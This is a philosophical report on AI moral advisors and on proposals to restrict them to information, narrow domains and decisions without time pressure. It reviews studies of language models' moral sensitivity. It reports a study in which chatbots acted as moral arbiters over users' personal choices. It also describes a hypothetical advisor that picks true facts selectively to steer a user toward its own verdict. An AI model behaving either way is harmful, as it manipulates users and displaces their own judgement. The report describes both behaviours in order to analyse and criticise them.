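# Limited roles for AI moral advisors: information, narrow domains and decisions without time pressure

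## What AI moral advisors are and which limits are proposed

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that advises a person on a moral decision but leaves the decision to them. Philosophers began to propose such systems in the 2010s, in a debate about moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people reason or behave better. Earlier proposals were mostly biomedical, such as drugs that act on serotonin to reduce aggression. Software seemed a milder way to the same end because it stays outside the body and users can switch it off. Supporters hoped it would make up for human failings such as haste, ignorance and partiality.

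Critics have doubted both that AI moral advisors would work as proposed and that people should want them to. Some still see a use for these systems within limits. This report covers three such limits: the advisor supplies information and leaves the moral verdict to the user, it works in only one domain, and people do not use it in emergencies.

### Advisors and machines that decide

A moral advisor differs from a machine that acts on its own moral judgement. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, gives the example of a driverless car with an algorithm for choosing between possible victims when an accident is unavoidable. The car acts on an answer its designers chose in advance, and nobody asks it for advice. An advisor's output has no effect until a person acts on it, which is why Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, class the advisor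 as decision support and say that using it would not override the user's moral agency.

The literature uses the abbreviation AMA for both "artificial moral advisor" and "artificial moral agent", which blurs the distinction between them. Some systems also fit both labels. Lara proposes a conversational assistant that would judge, without real-time human guidance, whether a user's moral reasoning is clear, logical and factually sound. He counts it as an artificial moral agent for that reason, though it would never decide what the user does. A system is therefore an advisor if it leaves the decision to the person, however much moral reasoning the software does.

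### Giubilini and Savulescu's design

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose the design that later critics mainly had in mind. They begin with small failures. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup into the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of. A shopper who wants genuinely free-range eggs has no time to look into the farms and goes by the picture on the box. The software would provide what these people lack, which is facts, time and attention rather than better values.

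Their model is the restaurant app. An ordinary app takes in information about a city, models it according to what the user wants (near, cheap, reasonably good), carries out the search and shows the places that qualify. Now suppose that the user also cares about animal welfare and wants a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food, or one whose meat comes only from non-intensive farms. The operation stays the same, except that one of the criteria is now a moral one. Spelled out, the advisor would work like this:

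1. The user states moral criteria. People who have no worked-out moral theory can answer questions about what they find right in various circumstances, and the software derives a set of rules from the answers. They can also pick a version that experts have prepared, for example a Catholic or a utilitarian one.
2. The software gathers the facts that those criteria make relevant, such as what each restaurant serves or how it pays its staff.
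3. It models the facts in the light of the criteria. For a strict utilitarian this means calculating expected utilities and nothing else. For other users, expected utility has whatever weight they give it beside their other commitments, religious ones for instance.
4. It ranks the options by how well they comply with the criteria and marks the best one.

Part of this already existed when they wrote. An American group, the Humane Eating Project, had an app that found restaurants with vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised dishes.

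The user's freedom to choose criteria is limited. Giubilini and Savulescu would have a pool of moral experts build in "moral filters" so that the advisor never recommends killing or stealing, whatever the user believes. They concede that killing or stealing is sometimes permissible, even obligatory, and that the advisor would be unreliable in such cases, but they argue that the cases are rare and that users would know about this limitation. Liu and colleagues think this reply is too simple, since moral principles conflict every day and not only in extreme situations. Their example is a filter against racial discrimination, which could conflict with a user's wish to give preference to minority-owned businesses.

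A *verdict* states what someone morally ought to do, all things considered. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor gives a weaker *conditional verdict*, such as "if you hold these principles, you ought to go to this restaurant." A user who dislikes the conclusion can go back and question the principles. Suppose a convinced utilitarian gets the advice to give half her income to charity. She might accept that her duties are more demanding than she had thought, decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much and abandon it. Giubilini and Savulescu count this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements as one of the design's strengths.

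Theirs is the best-known design for an advisor that defers to its user's values, but they do not intend the advice to depend on those values permanently. They think ethical relativism is indefensible and call the user-relative advisor a "first step" away from it. Later versions might suggest other values to the user or report what admired moral leaders chose in similar situations. Ideally, these versions would serve as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader".

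### What the design takes from the ideal observer

The subtitle of the 2017 paper refers to a theory that the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952. Firth held that moral statements are about how an ideal observer would react, so calling an act right means, roughly, that such an observer would approve of it. He gave the observer six features, and the software reproduces some of them better than others.

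| Firth's ideal observer | Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor |
|---|---|
| Omniscient: knows every non-ethical fact | Gathers only the facts that the user's criteria make relevant |
| Omnipercipient: holds all those facts in view at once | Processes the selected facts together, on a scale beyond human capacity |
| Disinterested: favours no person or thing in particular | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
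| Dispassionate: no emotion affects its judgement | The same, though it may advise the user on which emotions to foster or show |
| Consistent: reacts alike to like cases | Gives the same advice when the criteria, the relevant facts and the request are the same |
| Otherwise a normal human being | Is no person at all, but a normal person uses it |

The largest departure, which is not among the six, is that the advisor's judgements always refer to the user's principles. Firth's observer is "absolute", meaning that its judgements contain no reference to what any particular person likes or believes. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore call their version *quasi*-relativistic. They start from the user's principles partly out of respect for the user's autonomy and partly for a practical reason. Firth was trying to define morality, so he could not specify which facts are morally relevant without assuming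 the answer, and he had to make his observer omniscient. A working program cannot process every fact, so it needs a test of relevance, and the user's values supply one.

### Three types of AI moral enhancement

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) sorts the proposals by how much they leave for the person to do.

In *exhaustive* enhancement, the machine makes moral decisions and people carry them out, either because a device such as a brain implant directs their actions or because the system penalises those who deviate.

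In *auxiliary* enhancement, the user supplies values, the machine works out what they imply, and the user accepts or rejects the result. Lara and Deckers classify Giubilini and Savulescu's design as auxiliary, along with an earlier one by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen in which the user ranks values from a list.

In *Socratic* enhancement, which Lara and Deckers favour, the user proposes an answer and the machine asks about the facts, concepts and logic behind it, without recommending an action.

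Later writers still use these terms. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), for example, criticises exhaustive proposals for treating AI as an oracle when people are still working out much of what the oracle would have to know. Exhaustive systems are not advisors under the definition above, because the person no longer decides. The proposed limits apply to auxiliary and Socratic systems, and to a kind of system that none of these classifications was designed to cover.

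### Chatbots in the advisor's role

General-purpose chatbots now give moral advice to anyone who asks, although nobody designed them as moral advisors. For this reason, Liu counts ChatGPT as a form of artificial moral advisor in *Can AI be moral?*, a blog post for a research centre in Edinburgh. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) cites several surveys and studies as evidence that people increasingly discuss personal and moral decisions with chatbots and that many report following the advice. Researchers have also begun to test language models as moral advisors. One prompt in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) has a model describe the consequences of each action open to a person in a moral quandary, and another has it reason from a moral value to a precept for the situation. These prompts resemble the middle steps of the 2017 design.

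Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their advisor would protect autonomy because its advice starts from principles the user has supplied. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes a pattern in which this step was missing. In conversations of about ten to more than two hundred exchanges, the AI acted as moral arbiter over users' spending, dating, careers and gaming. It told them what they "should" and "must" do and did not bring them back to their own values. Users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, and often adopted the AI's standards as their own. The pattern is one of several in the study, and the description does not show how common it is.

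Ask Delphi, a research prototype from the Allen Institute for AI, gave simple verdicts, such as yes or no, on any moral dilemma a visitor typed in. It received 3 million questions within a few weeks in 2021, according to an article by two University of Michigan professors that Financiarul summarised in *De ce poate fi privit ChatGPT ca o autoritate*. Its makers said they had not intended it as a moral authority and feared that people would treat it as one.

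### The three limits

All of these limits appear in *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors*, a talk that Yuxin Liu gave in June 2023. Liu, then a doctoral researcher in psychology at the University of Edinburgh, spent most of it on objections to the idea of software as an ideal observer. People build the software, so it can reflect their prejudices. Any two acts differ in some way, so consistency depends on which differences should count. Lack of emotion does not by itself improve reasoning. Users who accept the advice passively may lose the skill of moral judgement, while others may keep only the advice that suits them.

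The concluding slide then asks whether all hope is lost, and lists three ways in which moral advisors may still be useful:

- as a provider of information (the *information limit*);
- in specific contexts, instead of as a general-purpose moral advisor (the *domain limit*);
- in situations that are not emergencies (the *time limit*).

The names in brackets are labels added for convenience. The time limit could also naturally extend to any decision that leaves the user no time to check the advice, even if it isn't an emergency.

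The slides do not argue separately for any of the three limits, and an earlier version of the talk, *On Moral AIs*, which Liu (2023) gave in Tokyo, does not list them. Liu describes the June talk as partly based on the 2022 paper with Adam Moore, Jamie Webb and Shannon Vallor, but that paper supports the limits only in part. Liu and colleagues argue there for a narrower advisor, intended for clinicians. They also worry about advice that prescribes an act, yet their advisor would offer "empirical and normative guidance", which is more than information. Their view of emergencies conflicts with the limit to decisions without time pressure, because they follow Giubilini and Savulescu in treating emergencies as a setting where an advisor might help most. A case for all three limits therefore also has to draw on other authors.

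The proposed limits restrict different things: what the advisor tells the user, which decisions it covers, and when people use it. A system can meet one limit but not another, so each has to be considered separately.

MedEthEx, a program for medical ethics, meets the domain limit because it keeps to a single field. Lara and Deckers contrast it with software that helps users reason instead of giving them a solution, so it breaks the information limit. Their own Socratic assistant meets the information limit because it recommends no act, but it breaks the domain limit because a user could bring it any moral question.

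Liu's blog post describes a tool that meets both of these limits. It calculates the carbon emissions of different ways to make a journey and leaves the choice to the traveller. If a traveller used it a minute before their train left, with no time to check the figures, that use would break the extended time limit, even though the software was the same. Using Ask Delphi at leisure for a decision months away met the time limit but broke the other two, because the site gave flat verdicts on every subject.

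## What it means to supply information rather than a verdict

A carbon calculator clearly supplies information, while Ask Delphi clearly gave verdicts when it answered yes or no. Most of what an advisor might tell someone falls between the two. Authors who agree that the user should decide still disagree about how close to a verdict the advisor's help may come.

### From facts to verdicts

The table below sorts an advisor's possible outputs from least to most directive, based on how much of the moral reasoning the advisor does before the user takes over. Different authors discuss these outputs separately, and this report has put them in order. In the example, a man is deciding whether to move his mother, who has dementia, into a care home.

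| Output | What the advisor might tell him |
|---|---|
| Non-moral facts | What the home charges and how many staff work there at night |
| Likely consequences | How likely his mother is to fall in her own house and in the home |
| People affected | His sister does most of the caring and would have further to travel |
| Available options | A live-in carer or a day centre would also be possible |
| Arguments on each side | His mother would be safer in the home, but she always said she wanted to stay in her house |
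| Inconsistencies in the user's view | He says her wishes come first, yet all his reasons are about safety |
| Conditional verdict | "If her wishes come first, you ought to keep her in her house" |
| Verdict | "You ought to keep her in her house" |

Facts, consequences, affected people and options don't appear to contain moral claims, but arguments do. For example, what a man's mother used to say gives him a reason only if her earlier wishes matter. On a strict reading, an advisor limited to information therefore can't present arguments. A broad reading lets it set out arguments and point out inconsistencies, since the user still has to decide which argument is stronger or which belief to give up. Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant needs the broad reading, because much of its work is to question the user's logic. The advisor for clinicians in Liu, Moore and colleagues' 2022 paper goes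 further and also offers normative guidance.

The conditional verdict is the disputed output. Giubilini and Savulescu build their advisor around it, and they would say that it leaves the user free. But it counts as information only when the user's principle settles the matter without further weighing or interpretation. If a diner's only criterion is that a restaurant serves no meat, "you ought to go to this one" adds nothing to "this is the one without meat". The man's principle is harder to apply. Suppose his mother said ten years ago that she wanted to stay in her house, and now says that she is lonely there. Someone has to decide which of these statements counts. An advisor that says "you ought to keep her in her house" has decided it for him, and the "if" that introduces the verdict makes this easy to miss.

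### Identifying, presenting and settling a dilemma

Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors: enhancing human ethical decision-making*, divide a moral advisor's work into three skills: identifying a moral dilemma, presenting it and settling it. In one of their examples, someone turns on a washing machine without knowing that the grid is under strain and that the extra load may bring a coal-fired plant into use. An advisor with access to the grid's data identifies the dilemma by warning her that her comfort now conflicts with her concern for the environment. It presents the dilemma by showing the load on the grid, what other households are using and what each available action would do. It helps settle the dilemma by suggesting actions.

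Identifying sounds like the least directive of these skills, but it already needs a moral standard. In the design that Tassella and colleagues sketch, the software learns a score *Q* for each action *a* in a situation *s* on each moral value *m*. It compares this with *Q*<sub>th</sub>, the score the action would have if its effects on that value were perfectly good. The user sets a threshold *ζ* for each value, between 0 and 100 percent. An action is acceptable if, for every value,

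*Q*(*s*, *a*, *m*) / *Q*<sub>th</sub>(*s*, *a*, *m*) ≥ *ζ*<sub>*m*</sub>

and a situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. Take a user who demands 80 percent on one value and 75 percent on another. An action that scores 8.5 and 8 out of a possible 10 passes. If she raises the second threshold to 85 percent the action fails, and if all the others fail too, the software reports a dilemma. The same situation can be a dilemma for her and not for her neighbour. Tassella and colleagues intend this, because they want the user to have a part in defining the problem.

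On the broad reading, an advisor can identify and present dilemmas and stay within the information limit. Settling falls partly inside and partly outside it, since the paper describes three ways to do it:

- The advisor lists the actions and the user picks one. The advisor may first remove any action that another one beats on every value.
- The user states her priorities in advance and the advisor finds the action that fits them best.
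- The advisor works out her priorities from questionnaires or even from constant observation of her daily life. Tassella and colleagues doubt that this is achievable yet and note that people might find it too intrusive.

Only the list leaves the verdict to the user. An advisor that picks an action from the user's stated priorities gives a verdict that depends on those priorities. If the advisor has inferred the priorities instead, the user is in a poor position to question them because she never stated them.

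The paper adds a fourth skill, helping users reflect on their preferences. A traveller who cares about the environment might decide to take the train instead of the plane for any journey under 300 km. Long flights can do more damage than short ones, so her rule may miss the most damaging trips. An advisor could calculate the difference and show it to her. Although it would give her only figures, she might change her principle as well as her next journey.

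### Cases that test the line

Even the carbon calculator, which looks like the purest case of non-moral information, depends on somebody's choice to calculate carbon, and Liu describes its purpose as helping the traveller reach an environmentally responsible option. The traveller made that choice herself if she asked for emissions because she cares about the climate, but the advisor made it if she asked only how to get to Vienna and it added the emissions unprompted. The washing-machine warning is also unprompted, though it relies on values that the user set beforehand.

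A list of facts can carry a moral view even when every item is true and useful. Giubilini and Savulescu quote the philosopher Peter Singer on what he would want to know before deciding whether it is right to eat meat: animals' capacity for suffering, how they are currently reared and slaughtered, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether the world would produce more or less food if people gave up meat. Gathering this evidence is the first stage for Singer. He would then assess it and combine it with his moral views, whatever they are. On the strict reading of the information limit, the advisor does the first stage and the user does the second.

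But Singer's items are nearly all about welfare. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill animals even painlessly would learn little from them. Someone who keeps kosher would ask which animal it was and how it was slaughtered, regardless of how much it suffered. A farmer's daughter might ask what would happen to people who raise livestock for a living, which is not on the list. An advisor that gave everyone Singer's list would give no verdict, but it would frame the question as one about welfare before the user had started to think about it.

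A ranking can amount to a verdict. If Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor ranked the options without marking the best one, the top option would still be its answer. The important difference is how the advisor orders the options. If a traveller asks for routes ranked by kilograms of carbon, the list reports a single measured quantity. Ranking them by overall ethical quality requires weights for carbon, cost and working conditions, and whoever sets those weights makes most of the decision.

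Even a filter that removes an option only when another is better on every value depends on which values it counts. Suppose the train takes eight hours, and the car takes nine and emits more. A filter that counts only time and emissions removes the car. A traveller who has to bring her father's wheelchair might have preferred the car if she had seen it.

In the last case, the advisor chooses a true fact because it will move the user. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to give up meat, and the advisor knows from earlier conversations that she kept a pig as a child. It tells her how the farm that supplies her butcher treats its pigs but leaves out the chickens, though it knows just as much about them. The fact it gives her is non-moral, at the least directive end of the table, but the advisor has in effect settled on a verdict and is using the fact to lead her to it. Giubilini and Savulescu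 would not necessarily object. They suggest that an advisor could encourage empathy through personal stories, media and games, and their ideal version may persuade.

An advisor that supplies only information can still steer a user toward a verdict by choosing which facts to report. If the information limit is to leave the verdict to the user, it must apply to the advisor's reasons for selecting a fact as well as to the form of the output. One check is whether the advisor would still have reported the fact if it had pushed the user the other way. Developers could test this by asking the same question on behalf of users who state the same values but have different sympathies, and comparing the facts each user gets.

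### The objection that no selection is neutral

In all these cases the advisor influences the user through what it selects. That suggests an objection to the information limit itself, which can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Any decision involves more true facts than an advisor can report, so the advisor has to select.
2. To help with a moral decision, it has to select the facts that are morally relevant.
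3. Which facts are morally relevant depends on what matters morally.
4. An advisor that selects facts therefore applies some view of what matters morally.
5. Different views lead to different selections, and a different selection can lead the user to a different verdict.

It follows that an advisor that supplies only information still favours some moral views over others.

Giubilini and Savulescu accept most of this, and it is one of their reasons for taking the test of relevance from the user's values.

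One objection to the second premise is that the advisor could answer only the question asked and leave the selecting to the user. This works for the traveller who asks about emissions, but not for the owner of the washing machine, who did not know there was anything to ask. People often consult an advisor because they are unsure what to look at, and an advisor that answered only literal questions would be of little use to them.

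The fifth premise is true, but how much it matters varies from case to case. People with opposed views often want the same facts. The man and his sister may disagree about the care home while both wanting to know how likely their mother is to fall, and an advisor that reports the risk favours neither of them. Selection matters most when a fact counts heavily on one view and not at all on another. For example, what their mother said about her house ten years ago may matter a great deal to one of them but not to the other, if the other thinks only her present comfort counts. An advisor could reduce the bias by including whatever is relevant on any reasonable view, but this would lengthen the list of facts, and deciding which views are reasonable is itself a moral judgement.

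Agreement on a value does not remove the problem, because the advisor still has to measure it. *Operationalisation* means turning a value into something measurable, such as measuring animal welfare by the share of meat-free dishes on a menu. By that measure, a steakhouse with twelve salads and eight steaks scores 60 percent. A small restaurant with one vegetable dish and one lamb dish from a well-run farm scores 50 percent, so it ranks lower. The Humane Eating Project's restaurant app made a similar choice when, as Giubilini and Savulescu report, it called the food it found "sustainable". A diner who took the word to mean low emissions could have ended up with humanely raised beef.

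Even the least directive outputs depend on how someone chose to measure a value, but a percentage looks like a plain fact without showing that choice. Letting users set thresholds does not solve this. In the design by Tassella and colleagues, a user can demand 90 percent on ecology instead of 75, but raising the threshold does not change what the software counts as ecology.

### Can language models find the morally relevant facts?

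The objection would apply even to an advisor that selected facts perfectly by the standards of some moral view. Actual models may also overlook facts that matter on almost any view. Researchers call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation *moral sensitivity*, and an advisor limited to supplying information depends on it more than on anything else.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) examined how researchers had tested the moral competence of language models. They searched for evaluations from 2020 to mid-2025, followed citations in both directions until no new papers turned up, and ended with 69 papers. All but one asked models for moral judgements. Only 23 tested moral sensitivity, some of them indirectly, and only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. By the survey's count, just one paper gave models a raw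 stream of information to work from. The others used scenarios whose writers had already picked out what mattered. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test how much this packaging matters. In the first, six models and a group of lay people responded to twelve scenarios from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and named any further information that would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each task. Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any task. The strongest, GPT-4o, had a log-odds coefficient of 0.33, which corresponds to winning about 58 percent of comparisons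 with a lay response.

The second experiment used twelve scenarios from an unpublished collection. The researchers had morally loaded language removed so that it would not give the answer away, and the scenarios now mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, according to 586 new assessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a coefficient of −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21 and DeepSeek's model −0.14, which correspond to winning about 41, 45 and 47 percent of comparisons. The other three did about as well as the lay people. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions. The models' weakness was therefore in the first steps, finding and weighting what matters, and an information-only advisor would do the finding for its user.

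The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The new scenarios were unpublished, more plainly worded and noisier, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes lowered the models' performance. GPT-4o, which rewrote the scenarios, was also one of the models tested and among those that matched the lay people. The researchers used the best of several human responses to each scenario, which set a higher standard than an average person's.

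Those models are now old. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 scenarios and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a scenario, first in a clean version and then with one of three kinds of noise: an emotional but unrelated story, irrelevant details within the scenario, or an old chat about something else. The researchers measured how close in meaning the two lists were. Average similarity ran from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for pairs of unrelated scenarios. The noise usually changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

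This test measures stability, which is only part of what an advisor needs. It compares each model with itself, whereas the assessors in 2025 compared models with people. A model could name the same features every time and always miss the same one. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave the same generic list in every case would get a perfect score. Because the score is an average over features, it can also hide a single omission, such as the sister in the care-home case. If nine features out of ten match at 0.86 and the closest match for the tenth is 0.60, the average is still 0.83.

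Omissions are easier to see when experts first write down what a good response should mention. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. The researchers tested models on half of the scenarios and used another language model to do the marking. The models' reasoning met between 32 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 69 percent (Qwen3-235B) of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations. Every model met at least 72 percent of the criteria for avoiding illegal or harmful advice. In a scenario about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning did not take the patients into account.

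These scores probably reflect the models' reasoning more than what a user would have read. Chiu, Lee and colleagues scored the reasoning that a model produces before its answer, and for commercial models they often had only a summary, which could easily leave out something the model had considered. Still, the gap suggests that a model can be good at avoiding harmful advice but much worse at telling a user everything that matters.

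Irrelevant material can also shift verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral choices, for instance about a picnic or a foul smell. In Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of choosing the rule-following action by over 30 percent on average, even where the right choice was obvious. GPT-4.1's judgements of other people's conduct did not shift significantly. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, across seven models, adding an emotional state to a scenario without changing the action reversed up to 20 percent of two-way moral judgements. More capable models were less susceptible.

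Kilov, Guyot and colleagues reused the stories from the study by Shaw and colleagues, and their models' lists of relevant features held steady. The case for limiting AI advisors to supplying information would be stronger if models were more reliable at listing relevant features than at judging. The two studies cannot establish this, because one tested mostly small models and the other mostly large ones. A fair comparison would ask the same models for both a list and a verdict under the same noise.

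### How much the replies answer

Defenders of limiting AI advisors to information can reply that the advisor should disclose what it has included and left out. It might state that its figures cover only carbon, or that it has omitted the effects on farmers, so that the user can ask for the rest. Disclosure answers the complaint that the influence is hidden, but it doesn't make the selection neutral. An advisor also can't disclose an omission it hasn't noticed, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

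Another reply is to let the user set the criterion of relevance, as Giubilini and Savulescu propose. This answers more of the objection. The advisor still applies a moral view, but the view is the user's own, so it no longer imposes somebody else's. Three problems remain:

- The user chooses the value, and someone else usually chooses the measure. The diner who asked for sustainable food had no part in defining it.
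- The user's blind spots become the advisor's. Someone who has never thought about how animals live will not ask for facts about it, and those may be the facts that would have changed his mind. The ability to help users reflect on their preferences is meant for such cases, but to use it the advisor has to look beyond the criterion it was given.
- Models may not follow every criterion equally well. When Chiu, Lee and colleagues asked models to reason within a given moral theory, the average score was 65.9 percent for Kantian ethics and 64.8 percent for utilitarianism. It was 58.0 percent for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 percent for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that serve each party's interests. A user who chose virtue ethics would have got a weaker advisor. Only 13 of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether users can steer a model's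 moral outlook at all.

The remaining reply compares the advisor with a human informant. A doctor who explains a patient's options selects facts, and so does a friend who knows about care homes. People still distinguish between asking the friend what a home is like and asking her whether to use it. If selecting facts always amounted to giving a verdict, that distinction would disappear, so the objection goes too far. An advisor limited to information does have some influence, but it may be much less than that of an advisor that gives verdicts. Someone who receives facts can weigh them and look for missing ones, while someone who receives only a verdict first has to find out which facts it rests on.

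An AI advisor does not have to select relevant features perfectly to be as useful as the people users would otherwise ask. In the second experiment by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, lay assessors judged professional philosophers to be no better than lay people at identifying these features.

An AI advisor's influence may still be more harmful than a friend's. The man probably knows that his friend put her own father in a home and regrets it, and he can allow for that. He knows much less about what shaped a model's choice of which facts to mention. Friends also differ, so one may mention what another leaves out. If a widely used model tends to leave out the sister who does the caring, it may do so for thousands of families.

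## Arguments for leaving the moral verdict to the user

Critics of AI moral advisors have raised four concerns that bear on what users gain when an advisor leaves the verdict to them, even if the information it supplies already influences them. People who take a verdict from a machine may not understand why the act is right. They may lose the skill of judging for themselves. They remain responsible for what they do. They may also have no way to tell a good verdict from a bad one. The critics do not state these arguments as numbered premises, so the versions below are reconstructions.

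### Understanding

People accept most facts on someone else's word. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) gives the example that Constantine XI was the last Byzantine emperor. Nobody alive can check this, but a reader who trusts historians knows it. *Moral deference* means believing that an act is right or wrong because someone else says so, without understanding the reasons. Many philosophers find this much stranger than deferring to historians, and Sarah McGrath has called the difference a puzzle.

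Alison Hills explains it by separating moral knowledge from moral understanding. On her account, which Richter (2026) discusses in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, a person who understands that an act is wrong also sees how the reasons make it wrong. Applied to AI advisors, the argument goes as follows:

1. Good moral action means acting for the reasons that make an act right, as well as doing the right thing.
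2. People can act for those reasons only if they grasp them.
3. Someone who defers to a verdict learns what is right without grasping the reasons.
4. An advisor that gives verdicts encourages deference, and an advisor that leaves the verdict to the user does not.

It follows that the advisor should leave the verdict to the user.

Hills also thinks understanding has practical benefits. Suppose an advisor tells the man from the care-home example to keep his mother in her house, and he does. A month later a neighbour offers to take her in. If he never understood why she should stay, he can't tell whether the same reasons count against the neighbour's offer, and he can't justify his decision when his sister asks him to.

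Defenders of deference reply that doing the right thing matters too. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), denies that moral testimony is any more problematic than other testimony. David Enoch bases his defence on the people who bear the consequences. If the man knows that his sister judges such matters better but still relies on his own judgement, he puts his mother at greater risk of being wronged so that he can reach the answer himself. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, similarly argue that someone who worries only about their own moral understanding is as much at fault as someone who doesn't worry about it at all.

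Enoch's point is strong, but it applies only when the user has good reason to think the adviser more reliable. It also leaves out everyone outside the case. Iskra Fileva, whose view Landes and colleagues report, holds that people owe it to their community to use their own moral reasoning. People who always defer benefit from others' thinking without contributing any, and they don't help catch an authority's mistakes. Gregory Kaebnick makes a related point in the Hastings Center's *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?*, an essay about an art installation in a Swiss church where a ChatGPT-powered hologram of Jesus answered visitors' questions. He compares moral rules to laws in a democracy, which citizens have to authorise together. Both points carry more weight when millions of people consult the same few models than when one man consults his sister.

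The fourth premise is the weakest. An advisor can give reasons with its verdict, and a user who follows those reasons is not deferring. The argument is therefore strong against bare verdicts like Ask Delphi's but much weaker against reasoned ones. Its defenders could answer that people who see the conclusion first will not work through the reasons, but only experiments can settle whether that is true.

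### Deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor introduced the term *moral deskilling* for the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. On her view, moral agents need practice "under the right conditions and with sufficient opportunity for repetition". The argument from deskilling uses this as its first premise:

1. People keep the skill of moral judgement only by practising it.
2. An advisor that gives verdicts does the judging for its users.
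3. Users who rely on it therefore practise less, and their judgement weakens.
4. This loss is serious, and gains in other skills do not make up for it.

An advisor should therefore leave the judging to its users.

The third premise is a prediction. Rodríguez-López and Rueda dismissed it in 2023 as an empirical claim with no supporting data, and added that people might instead learn from good advice. Later critics still describe deskilling as a risk. Landes and colleagues support the claim with an analogy to navigation apps, citing a 2020 study in which habitual GPS use harmed people's spatial memory. The analogy is imperfect because a driver who follows the app lets it choose every turn, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a care home still makes dozens of small moral choices that day without it. But people are likely to ask a chatbot about their hardest decisions, which may be the ones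 that exercise judgement most.

To test this directly, researchers could give some people an advisor that issues verdicts and others one that only informs them, take both away after some months, and compare how the two groups handle new cases. They would first have to agree on how to score moral judgement, which is harder to measure than the ability to find one's way home.

Kaebnick questions the fourth premise. He writes that if an AI is really good at a role, it is not obviously bad for people to lose the skill for it. Landes and colleagues answer with a distinction from Vallor. Reading a map is valuable only because it gets people where they want to go, but moral skill is valuable in itself, as part of a good character. On this view, someone who could be just and compassionate only with a machine's help would be a diminished person, even if the machine never failed. Readers who care only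 about outcomes will not accept this, but they may still worry about what Landes and colleagues call decoupling, in which a user who loses access to the advisor is no better at moral decisions than before using it, and perhaps worse.

The deskilling argument also counts against advisors that only give information. Vallor treats attention to the morally important features of a situation as part of moral skill, and such an advisor can do much of this noticing for its users. If it always tells them who else their decisions affect, they may stop considering this themselves. So if deskilling is real, withholding the verdict protects only the last step of moral judgement.

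### Responsibility

Liu and colleagues take an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. In wartime, a young man cannot decide whether to join the fight or stay at home with his mother, who lives only for him. He could ask a priest. But he would pick a priest whose inclinations he knew, so he would already be choosing the kind of answer he would get. Afterwards he would still have to decide whether to take the advice. With an AI in the priest's place, the argument is:

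1. Choosing an advisor is the user's own act, and it partly settles what the advice will be.
2. Accepting, rejecting or ignoring the advice is also the user's own act.
3. People are responsible for their own acts.

Consulting a machine therefore does not hand over the decision or the responsibility for it.

The first premise fits Giubilini and Savulescu's design well, since a user who selects the Catholic version of their advisor does much the same as the young man who selects a priest. But most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice probably chose it for other reasons and may not know its moral leanings, so the premise fits chatbots badly. Richter cites a study in which more recent versions of ChatGPT gave mostly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, and points out that users may not realise this. These users are more like a young man who asks a stranger in the street for advice. He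 still has to decide what to do with that advice, so the second premise supports the conclusion without the first.

However, this conclusion doesn't support limiting the advisor to information. Sartre's example shows only that a verdict does not excuse the person who follows it. If users stay responsible whatever the advisor tells them, the advisor doesn't need to withhold its verdict to keep them responsible.

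A case for withholding verdicts needs a further premise, such as that people who receive them come to feel that the machine has decided. Richter warns of this, and argues that people should not readily defer to AI systems on moral questions because such systems cannot bear responsibility. Limiting the advisor to information would then guard against users' mistaken belief that the decision was not theirs. Defenders could instead say that a responsible person must be able to answer for the decision, and "The software recommended it" will not satisfy the man's sister. But to answer her he needs to understand the reasons, so this version depends on the argument from understanding, and a verdict with good reasons attached would also meet that need.

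### The problem of the criterion

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus asked how anyone could tell true claims from false ones without a criterion, and how anyone could know that a criterion was right without already being able to tell true from false. Liu and colleagues see the same difficulty in moral advice:

1. Moral advice benefits people only if they can tell good advice from bad.
2. To tell the difference, they must already know what good moral advice is.
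3. People who know this have little need of the advice.

Verdicts are therefore largely redundant for users who can assess them and unsafe for users who cannot.

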